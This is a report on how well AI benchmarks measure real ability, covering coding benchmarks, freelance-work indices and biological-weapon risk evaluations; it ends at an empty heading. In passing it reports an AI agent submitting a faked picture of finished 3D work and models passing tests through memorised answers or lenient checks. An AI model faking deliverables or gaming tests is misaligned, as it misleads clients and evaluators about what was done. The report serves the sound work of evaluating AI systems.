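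Researchers made ease of scoring an explicit requirement for at least one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes how they selected its 23 tasks from a larger collection of 204. They chose tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater, but also required plenty of examples and scoring by exact match or multiple choice. This excluded hard tasks that needed human judges.

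Reusing data saves work, and 42.6% of the benchmarks in the review took at least some items from earlier ones. Still, 43.3% included items that their designers had written by hand, which takes more effort.

Designers also want other people to use their benchmarks, and a familiar test makes it easy to compare a new model with older ones. HELM, a widely used evaluation project, chose tests for its main leaderboard partly for their clarity, adoption and reproducibility. It also considered whether a test was recent and whether leading models already scored near the maximum. These criteria are sensible for comparing models, but they favour popular tests that anyone can mark the same way, and they do not include usefulness for a particular decision.

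Conferences may reward the same choices, because automatic scoring lets researchers report results for many models before a deadline. The review cannot confirm this because it covers only accepted papers, and its reviewers recorded what benchmark designers did without asking them why.

The review also doesn't show a drift towards exact matching. Bean and colleagues report that the number of benchmark papers rose each year, but they don't report whether the share using exact matching also rose. They have published their coding of the papers, so someone could check, although the early years would be hard to judge because only 14 of the 2,189 papers from the keyword search date from 2018 or 2019.

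### The case for artificial tasks

Some designers use artificial tasks for a better reason than convenience, which is that they can isolate one ability, such as finding a route across a simple map. If a model fails to book a business trip, it may have misread the request, miscalculated the cost or clicked the wrong button, and an engineer who wants to fix the problem needs to know which. Designers can also control what each character in an invented conversation has heard, so there is a clear answer to what each one should believe. Every model faces the same conditions, which makes the results easier to compare.

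The review's advice partly supports this approach. Bean and colleagues tell designers to measure only the ability they are interested in, but also to justify a benchmark's relevance to real applications. These aims can conflict, since realistic tasks usually need several abilities at once. The researchers accept that designers will have to make trade-offs and ask them to explain their choices.

The defence is strongest when someone will use the result to improve the ability being tested. It is weaker when a company wants to know whether the model is ready for customers, because a model can do well on each separate skill and still fail to combine them. A designer could check whether models with higher scores also do better at the real job, but very few of the reviewed papers made this comparison.

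### Work since the review

Kearns, a co-author of the review, tried to quantify construct validity. If several tests measure the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the others. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Scores on two tasks that involved recalling details from lists correlated at .93, while scores on a task about sports and a logic puzzle about liars correlated at only .11.

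Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so an apparent shared ability may partly reflect size. Adjusting for size reduced the average correlation between tasks from .64 to .48. With an older statistical method, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns's method, which adjusts for size and assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve, produced three main factors, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets these as separate abilities, one of which involves keeping track of several steps.

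Kearns presents the dominant factor as largely a proxy for size. But a version that used the S-shaped curve but no information about size produced almost the same three-way split, so the curve probably explains most of the change. The new method predicted scores on unseen tasks slightly better than a rival method, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = .637).

Even a clear success would not have shown that the tests measure something useful in the real world. Correlations between tests can suggest only that they measure the same thing, and all 19 tasks were multiple choice, with scenarios that Kearns describes as quite contrived. Kearns also did not recode the 445 benchmarks or add newer ones, so the thesis does not show whether designers' habits have changed since 2024.

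Some newer benchmarks avoid exact matching. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) has 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, each of which opens a longer conversation. Models must cite sources for their factual claims, and an automated judge searches the web for evidence. This takes more work than comparing an answer with a stored one, but it lets researchers test the kind of long, detailed answer that a lawyer or doctor might read.

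## SWE-bench Verified: passing tests and acceptable code

Programming seems to avoid the limits of exact matching, because a computer can run different versions of the same program and check what each one does. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI released in August 2024, uses this method to score AI models' repairs to real software. A software team that uses AI has to answer a different question, whether it would accept the repair.

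### How a repaired fault becomes a task

Open-source projects publish their code so that anyone can suggest improvements. On GitHub, a site that hosts many of these projects, users report faults as "issues" and programmers propose repairs as "pull requests". A project's maintainers review each pull request and merge the ones they accept into the official code.

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, used issues that 12 software projects written in Python had already resolved. One issue was that Django, a toolkit for building websites, wrongly accepted usernames ending in a line break. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix.

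OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how hidden tests grade a model's solution. Some tests fail on the faulty code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others pass both before and after the real fix, so they catch changes that break something else. The model must pass every test to get credit for the task.

Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair because the issue was ambiguous or the tests demanded details it did not mention. For the Verified version, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and kept 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide from a research group that runs the benchmark independently, says that 93 developers took part. The screening made the marking fairer but probably made the tasks less realistic, since it favoured clearly described faults.

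The benchmark became popular because it used real faults, needed no expert markers, and at first separated good models from weaker ones. AI companies routinely reported their scores on it when they launched leading models. OpenAI also had a safety reason to follow such scores, because its Preparedness Framework involves tracking and forecasting how well models can do software work on their own. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, adds that companies use coding scores to decide which tools to buy.

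A safety team wants to know what a model can do at its best, even if the code is poorly written, while a company buying a coding tool also needs to know whether the code will be easy to maintain.

### What maintainers thought of the repairs

METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes as if they were deciding whether to merge them. The maintainers worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The changes came from GPT-5 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude, and most had passed the hidden tests.

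The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had merged years earlier. METR did not tell them which changes came from people. They accepted only 68% of the human repairs, so even good code had a fair chance of rejection. Reviewers differ in taste, and a project's standards can change.

METR adjusted for this by dividing the share of AI changes that maintainers accepted by the share of human changes they accepted. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes and 68% of the human changes, the model's adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. The automatic score needs no adjustment, because all the human changes pass the tests.

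METR reports that the average gap between the automatic score and the acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. Together these figures imply the following averages:

| | AI models | Human repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the hidden tests | 58% | 100% |
| Accepted by maintainers | 23% | 68% |
| Accepted, relative to human repairs | 23/68 = 34% | 100% |

The adjusted gap is 24 percentage points (58 − 34). METR counted every change that failed the tests as a rejection, so the percentages cover all the tasks the models attempted.

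The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 human repairs. If we treat them as a random sample, the true acceptance rate for such repairs could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. Even 16 points is a large difference for anyone who took the benchmark score at face value.

The gap also depends on who reviews the code. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so the pytest figure may partly reflect that reviewer's strictness.

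### Why they rejected working code

Maintainers rejected some changes over style, such as code that was too long or ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others for more serious errors that the hidden tests had missed, such as failing to fix the reported fault or breaking other code. Style preferences therefore do not fully explain the gap between passing the tests and being accepted.

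Models with similar benchmark scores could also differ in code quality. GPT-5 had 61 changes that passed the tests and went to review, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models. A team choosing between the two would have learned little from their automatic scores.

METR also estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time, measuring length by how long the task takes a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the test results and eight minutes based on the maintainers' judgements. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length, but METR considers the large difference between them reliable. The choice of figure would greatly change the starting point for a forecast of when AI will do a day's work unaided.

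METR draws limited conclusions from its results because the agents had one attempt at each task, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments from reviewers and revises the code. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study came out in late 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The study is therefore weak evidence of how good today's models are, but it still shows that code can pass tests without being acceptable.

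The review also differed somewhat from normal code review. Maintainers lacked the automatic checks they usually use, and some may have recognised the old human-written fixes. But METR told them to ignore whether a change included proper tests, which probably helped the AI models.

There is only weak evidence that the gap widened as developers tuned their models to the benchmark. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. It shrank to 4.1 points, with a very large margin of error, when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release.

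### Why OpenAI dropped the benchmark

By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks they examined. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. For example, the tests for one repair to the code-checking tool pylint required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the issue. A programmer who fixed the fault but chose another name would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for work that was missing from the description. One task described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests covered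 three.

The audit chose difficult tasks, so the 59.4% error rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. But at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, had serious flaws. A model that failed all of those and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best models were already close to that figure, so further gains would have been weak evidence that they were better programmers.

Models could do better than this if the answers were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included details from the release notes for a later version of Django. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix for Django's usernames from the task's ID.

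OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. It may have had a commercial motive, since METR notes that Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history. But OpenAI published examples that anyone can check, and it said contamination affected its own model as well as its rivals'.

The audit also complicates METR's result. METR assumed that changes which failed the tests would have failed human review too, and in a small check it found only one task out of 27 where the tests had rejected a valid repair. OpenAI's figures suggest such rejections may be more common. Suppose the tests wrongly rejected a model's changes on 16% of tasks, and maintainers would have accepted those changes at the same rate as the ones that passed. METR's adjusted gap would then shrink by about ten points but not disappear.

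### The successor's problems

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark as well. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

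An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final judgement, confirming 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and confirmed 249. As before, many tests were too strict or checked for requirements the instructions didn't mention. Others were too lenient and let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers chose leniency as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

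If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score only 70% on those, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. The models may have passed lenient tests, guessed what strict ones required or reproduced memorised answers.

OpenAI attributes the problem to where the tasks come from. Maintainers and contributors often discuss a repair at length, and the tests they write are meant to check that particular repair, not every other way of fixing the same fault. A program can easily gather thousands of these tasks from public records, but someone then has to find out which ones are fair. OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write tasks specifically for testing models.

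Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard have an audit trail, including checks for leaked answers, a list of hidden requirements and a second score on any cleaner set of tasks. This would help a buyer judge whether a score is sound, but even a sound score for passing tests would not show whether maintainers would want the code.

### FrontierCode

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to build a benchmark around that question. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe how more than 20 open-source developers each wrote tasks for projects they maintain and listed what they would require before merging a solution. Some requirements are "blockers", and a solution that misses any of them scores zero. The others, such as readability, add to the score of a solution that meets all the blockers.

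One task asks for a new function that prints warnings, to be used throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The user would see the same message either way, so an ordinary test of the program's output would have missed the problem. The maintainer treated it as a blocker because a later change to the new function would affect only the first line.

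FrontierCode is also designed to avoid the faults of older benchmarks. If a solution uses an unexpected name for a function, an AI model can adapt the tests to fit it. Each task's creator tries to pass it with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a good but unusual solution to check that it passes. If the model being evaluated writes its own tests, the grader runs them on the original faulty code, where they should fail.

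Lu and colleagues report that these measures cut marking errors by 81% compared with SWE-Bench Pro, but they are inconsistent about what the figure covers. In some places it covers only bad solutions that pass, and in another it also covers good solutions that fail.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from October, introduced larger tasks and stricter requirements. Models now have to infer more of what the maintainer wants, such as fixing the same fault in a second place that the instructions do not mention. The new version changed the comparison between models considerably:

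| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Cognition designs and marks the test, and it also makes SWE-2, one of the models tested. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the model's score of 50.0% as nearly equal to that of a leading Claude model, at a much lower price. On the harder version a month later, SWE-2 scored about half as much as Opus 5.5. Cognition deserves some credit for publishing a result that makes its product look worse. A customer who chose SWE-2 because of the earlier score might want to reconsider, at least for large tasks with vague instructions.

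In November, Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), at 49.1%. This score is not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. A model that cleared every blocker on 60 out of 100 tasks and averaged 80% on those would score 48%. Its pass rate, 60%, would be more useful to a team that cares mainly about whether it can merge the code.

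Programs and AI graders apply the maintainers' written requirements, but no maintainer reads the solutions. The score is therefore still a proxy for acceptance, although a much closer one than the old tests. Asking maintainers directly, as METR did, would be a good way to check the score.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index applies the same kind of test to freelance work in general. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed it with the data company Scale AI. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with a professional's on the same project, and the main score is the share of projects where they judge the AI's version at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the standard is whether a paying client would accept the work.

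The 240 projects include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, says the projects came from verified freelancers on the hiring site Upwork and took professionals a median of 11.5 hours.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026, and Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in Anthropic's November results, about twice the score of Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. An employer who ruled out AI for such work because of the first result would have had good reason to reconsider within a year.

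Some of the increase comes from better ways of using the models. By July, a second AI agent was reviewing each piece of work like a demanding client and sending it back for changes. The Decoder reports that agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs for each project. These gains are real for an employer who can use the same set-up, but they make it hard to tell how much the models themselves improved.

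The July result was also incomplete, because US export controls interrupted the testing of Fable 5 after 218 projects. Even if Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6%, above the next best model's 8.3%.

### What these measures cost and leave out

FrontierCode takes a lot of work to write but fairly little to mark. The first version had 150 tasks, each of which took its author more than 40 hours. The total of over 6,000 hours is about three years of full-time work by people with rare expertise. Once the tasks are written, developers can test a new model without asking the maintainers to read anything.

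The Remote Labor Index needs human evaluators for every new model. The Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges instead, but the judges overstated GPT-5.5's score nearly threefold and Opus 4.8's by about two and a half times. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a faked picture of the finished work, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model. The AI judges did rank the agents in roughly the right order, so they might help a developer compare two versions of an agent, but not help an employer decide whether to rely on one.

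The July tests allowed up to $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, so a full run could cost up to $36,000 for Fable 5 and $12,000 for each of the others, excluding evaluators' pay. The projects were worth about $144,000 in total, or $600 each. If a client spent the full $150 on every attempt, each acceptable result would cost $932 at July's success rate and $363 at November's. On these figures, hiring a professional would have been cheaper than using the AI in July but more expensive in November.

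That comparison leaves out the client's time. Someone has to inspect all the work to find the acceptable 41%, and checking a building design may take an expert hours. The projects that AI completes successfully may also be the cheaper ones. Similarly, Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, which includes independent runs of FrontierCode 2.0, reports what companies charge for using each model but does not focus on the cost of engineering or supervision. Reviewing the code could easily cost a software team more than generating it.

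Both measures also leave out what happens after the agent submits its work. A real client can ask for revisions, which might fix many of the failures. A maintainer may discover a year later that a change they accepted makes the program harder to extend. An average score also counts all failures equally, although an ugly logo does less harm than a security hole.

Outsiders cannot easily check the new measures for the kinds of flaws that OpenAI found in the old ones. Cognition keeps its tasks private to prevent contamination, which also prevents an independent audit like the one that found flaws in SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", but labels both *FrontierCode 1.1* and the *Remote Labor Index* "Not enough info".

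An employer can avoid some of these problems by testing models on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of general AI capabilities. Another employer might have easier work or lower standards, but it would still be judging the models on tasks it was considering giving them.

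## Tests of whether AI models help people make biological weapons

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security to stop thieves from copying it. A developer that underestimates how much its model would help someone make a biological weapon may not get the chance to correct the mistake, whereas an employer who picks the wrong coding agent can discard the agent's work and try another.

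Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use similar thresholds for biological weapons risk, as Ho and Berg (2025) explain in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an audit of eight developers for Epoch AI. A model meets the threshold if it would meaningfully help people with few resources and a basic scientific education make biological weapons. Testers usually compare what these people could do with the model to what they could do with the internet alone, so a model can know a lot of biology without meeting the threshold.

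Developers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they rely on proxy tests, which range from quizzes to weeks of laboratory work. The more realistic tests generally take longer.

### Quizzes and practical know-how

Multiple-choice tests are the easiest to run. One of them, WMDP, has 1,273 biology questions, many of which reminded Ho and Berg of a science quiz. Another, LAB-Bench, covers a broader range of research skills. In one part, the model must find errors that the designers inserted into published procedures, although a malicious person could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that leading models had largely saturated both tests.

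The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a harder test that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, designed to measure the practical know-how people normally learn in a laboratory. Each question describes a procedure that has gone wrong, often with a picture, and the model must select every correct statement about it and no incorrect ones. If a question had five statements, random guessing would succeed about once in 32 tries. Virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in early 2025 and outperformed 94% of the experts.

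Anthropic considered the VCT saturated by May 2025, because even its previous model had beaten the experts' average. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since a score of 43.8% left plenty of room for improvement. The test could still be used to compare models, but Anthropic could no longer use it to rule out danger once every new model passed. A benchmark can therefore stop being useful for a decision well before it is saturated.

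The VCT also doesn't measure how well a novice could use a model's help. In Cai's talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a member of SecureBio's AI team points out that the test measures only single questions and answers. A novice might not know what to ask next, or might follow bad advice that a virologist would reject.

### Expert judgement and written plans

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length to see how much dangerous help they can get from it. Staff of the consulting firm Deloitte spent three days doing this with Claude Opus 4, then reported on whether releasing it without stronger safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk, which is almost exactly what Anthropic had to decide. The method has no maximum score, so it does not saturate in the usual way. However, it takes up the time of rare specialists, and a different team might reach a different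 conclusion. It also can't show how much help a novice would get, because experts know which questions to ask.

A paper-based uplift trial recruits people with less expertise and scores the plans they write. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the early studies. One from 2023 gave AI models to three small groups of students and reported alarming results, but it had no comparison group. The RAND Corporation then randomly assigned 45 people to plan with or without AI, and OpenAI ran a study with 100. Neither study found a statistically significant benefit from AI.

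A more recent study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found a large effect. In it, 57 novices worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, according to a comparison of such studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). But the tasks included the VCT and LAB-Bench, so the result mainly shows that AI helps novices do well on tests that AI already does well on.

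Written trials take from days to months. Even a perfect plan would not show that its author could carry it out.

### What developers chose to test

Ho and Berg found that automatically marked benchmarks made up about 40% of the biological risk tests that Anthropic reported for its latest model, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are based on small numbers of tests. OpenAI's 50%, for example, was two tests out of four. Meta gave few details of its testing. The other four developers in the audit (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had reported no biological risk tests.

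Uplift trials were rarer still. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with having run one. (OpenAI and Meta had run them on earlier models.)

The audit does not show a general drift towards easy tests. Anthropic's 2024 report on Claude 3 covered two or three tests of biological risk in a few paragraphs. Its report on Claude Opus 4, about 15 months later, covered ten in more than ten pages, including red-teaming and an uplift trial. OpenAI seemed to be moving the other way, as its section on o3 was much shorter than those on its previous models.

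Secrecy also makes the expensive tests hard for outsiders to interpret. Ho and Berg accept that publishing some questions could help a terrorist, but they see no such danger in publishing the range of possible scores. Companies may also be tempted to test lightly or under-report, because a worrying result would delay a release.

### SecureBio's case for benchmarks

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends benchmarks as one of four tiers of evidence. Theoretical arguments are the weakest and the easiest to produce. Tests done on a computer come next, followed by uplift studies in real laboratories. An actual attack or near miss would be the most conclusive evidence, though investigators might still struggle to prove that AI had made the difference.

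SecureBio argues that benchmarks are the best affordable evidence. It estimates that developing one costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for a good laboratory study, and that rerunning it on a new model costs much less. A model that does badly despite testers' best efforts to help it probably lacks the ability. Still, wrongly concluding that a model is safe would do far more harm than a false alarm.

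The cost gap is sometimes narrower. METR (2026) puts the cost of the largest laboratory trial so far at $1.9 million, compared with about $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. METR (2026), written by a researcher who helped run the trial, argues that recruiting skilled staff is harder than raising the money. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, whereas companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out while the participants were in the laboratory.

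SecureBio makes several of these benchmarks, so it has a stake in their use, but it acknowledges their faults, including that nobody understands well how scores relate to harm. Its argument that low scores can rule out danger is sound, but less useful now that leading models no longer score badly. SecureBio proposes running occasional laboratory trials, finding which benchmark scores correlate with success in them, and using those benchmarks to test each new model. This would make cheap tests far more informative, but researchers have not yet found which scores correlate with that success.

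### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4 needed the company's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which are meant to make a model harder to misuse or steal. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun preparing these safeguards before any of its models needed them. It could therefore act on uncertain evidence without starting from scratch.

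In the model's system card, a report on its testing, Anthropic gives a level of concern for most of its tests:

| Test | Level of concern | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper-based uplift trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control group's score; significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Expert red-teaming | None fixed | Substantially more risk in some parts of the process |
| Two long tasks, best of five attempts | Below 50% rules out ASL-3; above 80% indicates it | 83% and 72% |
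| VCT | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, like the previous model |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Human level or better on three |
| 33 knowledge questions marked by experts | Better than experts on 27 | Better on 17 |

Results on the knowledge questions suggested that Opus 4 was safe, but Anthropic considered the marking unreliable. The VCT result did not distinguish Opus 4 from its predecessor, which had not needed ASL-3. The most informative results therefore came from the red-teaming, the long tasks and the uplift trial.

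In the trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan, and Deloitte graded the results. The average score was 25% with the internet alone and 63% with Opus 4. Every participant made errors serious enough to ruin the plan. Anthropic judged the 2.53-fold uplift to be within its acceptable range, but close enough to the limit that it could not rule out needing ASL-3.

This caution seems justified, because the ratio is very sensitive to the control group's score. If that group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been 2.8 times. Anthropic gives a margin of ±13 percentage points for both averages, so a difference of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance.

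Anthropic attributes the limits to a "threat analysis" but does not show how it reached them. Ho and Berg point out that the higher limit, five times the control group's score, would have been 125%. If 100% was the maximum score, no model could have reached that limit. Anthropic also described the higher limit as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but the system card gives no formula. Ho and Berg suggest that raw uplift may be the gain divided by the AI group's score, which would make Opus 4's result (63 − 25)/63, or 0.60.

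Anthropic had published limits that others could criticise, whereas Ho and Berg found no clear limits for individual tests at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Ho and Berg largely agreed with Anthropic's decision because the evidence made it plausible that Opus 4 could help an amateur make a weapon, though it did not show this.

In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan similarly said the company was not certain that its new Claude model posed a severe risk, but had not ruled out that it could help "a novice terrorist". Doubt was enough to trigger the safeguards, so the unexplained upper limit mattered less. If Anthropic had required proof of danger, a limit that no model could reach might have kept the safeguards off.

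The public still had to trust Anthropic's judgement about which results were close enough to cause concern. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, scored 55% and 63.5% on the long tasks, also too high to rule out ASL-3 under Anthropic's limits. But its uplift was only 1.70 times and the red-teamers were less worried about it, so Anthropic released it without the extra safeguards. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical essay from around the time of the release, pointed out that safety policies like Anthropic's are voluntary, since the United States has no binding rules for the most advanced models.

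### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Anthropic also ran a small laboratory trial in 2024, in which eight people carried out fairly basic procedures. AI made no apparent difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. Another pilot, with ten people, found signs of a benefit but was too small to establish one.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the first large trial, held in the summer of 2025. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave about half of them the internet and AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with the models' safety filters switched off. The others had only the internet. Over 39 four-hour sessions, both groups attempted five tasks representing skills needed to make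 a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. The results surprised nearly everyone who had made a prediction:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
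| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The forecasts come from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues. The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, although they knew the most about laboratories.

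So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Even if the odds had tripled, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial would have missed the effect about a quarter of the time.

Other results were consistent with a modest benefit from AI. On the core task with the highest success rate, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. The share of participants who reached each intermediate step was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of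 0.74 to 2.62.

Participants could use Opus 4, among other models, so the trial comes closest to testing Anthropic's decision. The top of that range is just below the 2.8 times that Anthropic considered acceptable. However, Anthropic's figure compares scores for written plans, while the trial's compares success rates in the lab, so the two may not be comparable. Participants also received the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But an attacker might be more determined than a paid volunteer and have longer than eight weeks.

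The result came nine months after Anthropic had to decide. METR suggests running trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use for each release. If a trial showed more danger than expected, a company could strengthen the safeguards on models it had already released. As METR acknowledges, this works only if the risk is tolerable in the meantime and the company can still control the model. It would not work for a model that people had already downloaded.

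### Why AI did not help more

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND, complicates the trial's apparent finding that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. It describes a core task that began with choosing the right materials from a list. This step needed only a computer, so an AI model should have been able to help.

In the original data, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials, but only 12 of them completed the task, which suggests a 21% success rate for the practical work. However, many of the 56 had also requested the wrong materials, and laboratory notebooks showed that some had used those instead. Only 29 people had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. If only those 29 had a real chance of succeeding, the practical success rate was as high as 41%.

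The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes. This is a good reason to expect a larger effect in a new trial, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be, because the people who chose wrongly might also have been worse at the practical work.

Participants did not always use the models well either. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. The longer people used AI, the less they thought it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

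### From a test score to the risk of an outbreak

Policymakers need to know what such results imply about the chance of a disaster. To find out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology experts and superforecasters in a 2025 study to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused outbreak that would kill more than 100,000 people or do more than $1 trillion in damage. It then asked what the risk would be if AI could match a top team of human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The experts' median estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, and the superforecasters' from 0.38% to 0.7%.

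These answers turn the score into something a government could act on. If we count each outbreak as $1 trillion in damage, the experts' estimated increase of 1.2 percentage points adds $12 billion a year to expected losses, and the superforecasters' adds about $3 billion. A safeguard that removed most of the extra risk would be worth $1 billion a year on either estimate, but would be worth $8 billion only on the experts'.

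AI might not be responsible for the whole increase in these figures, because other technologies may also have made attacks easier by the time AI matches a team of experts on the VCT. Nobody can check the estimates against a record of such outbreaks, and the experts may expect too much from AI, as the virologists and biosecurity experts did in the laboratory trial.

Parry and colleagues tested whether laboratory evidence would change forecasters' risk estimates. After learning the results of the trial, 26 of 65 forecasters lowered their estimate of the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median rose to 0.7% when forecasters considered a hypothetical future trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without.

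It seems strange that a fivefold benefit in a laboratory would roughly double the estimated risk when a high score on a written test, the VCT, multiplied the experts' estimate by five in the earlier study. The two surveys used different mixes of people, which may explain some of the difference. But the difference could also mean that experts read too much into the VCT. If so, a government that relied on their answers might overreact to a good score.

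The estimates also became more similar in the second survey. Participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so some may simply have moved their estimates towards the group's.

### The sceptics and the replies

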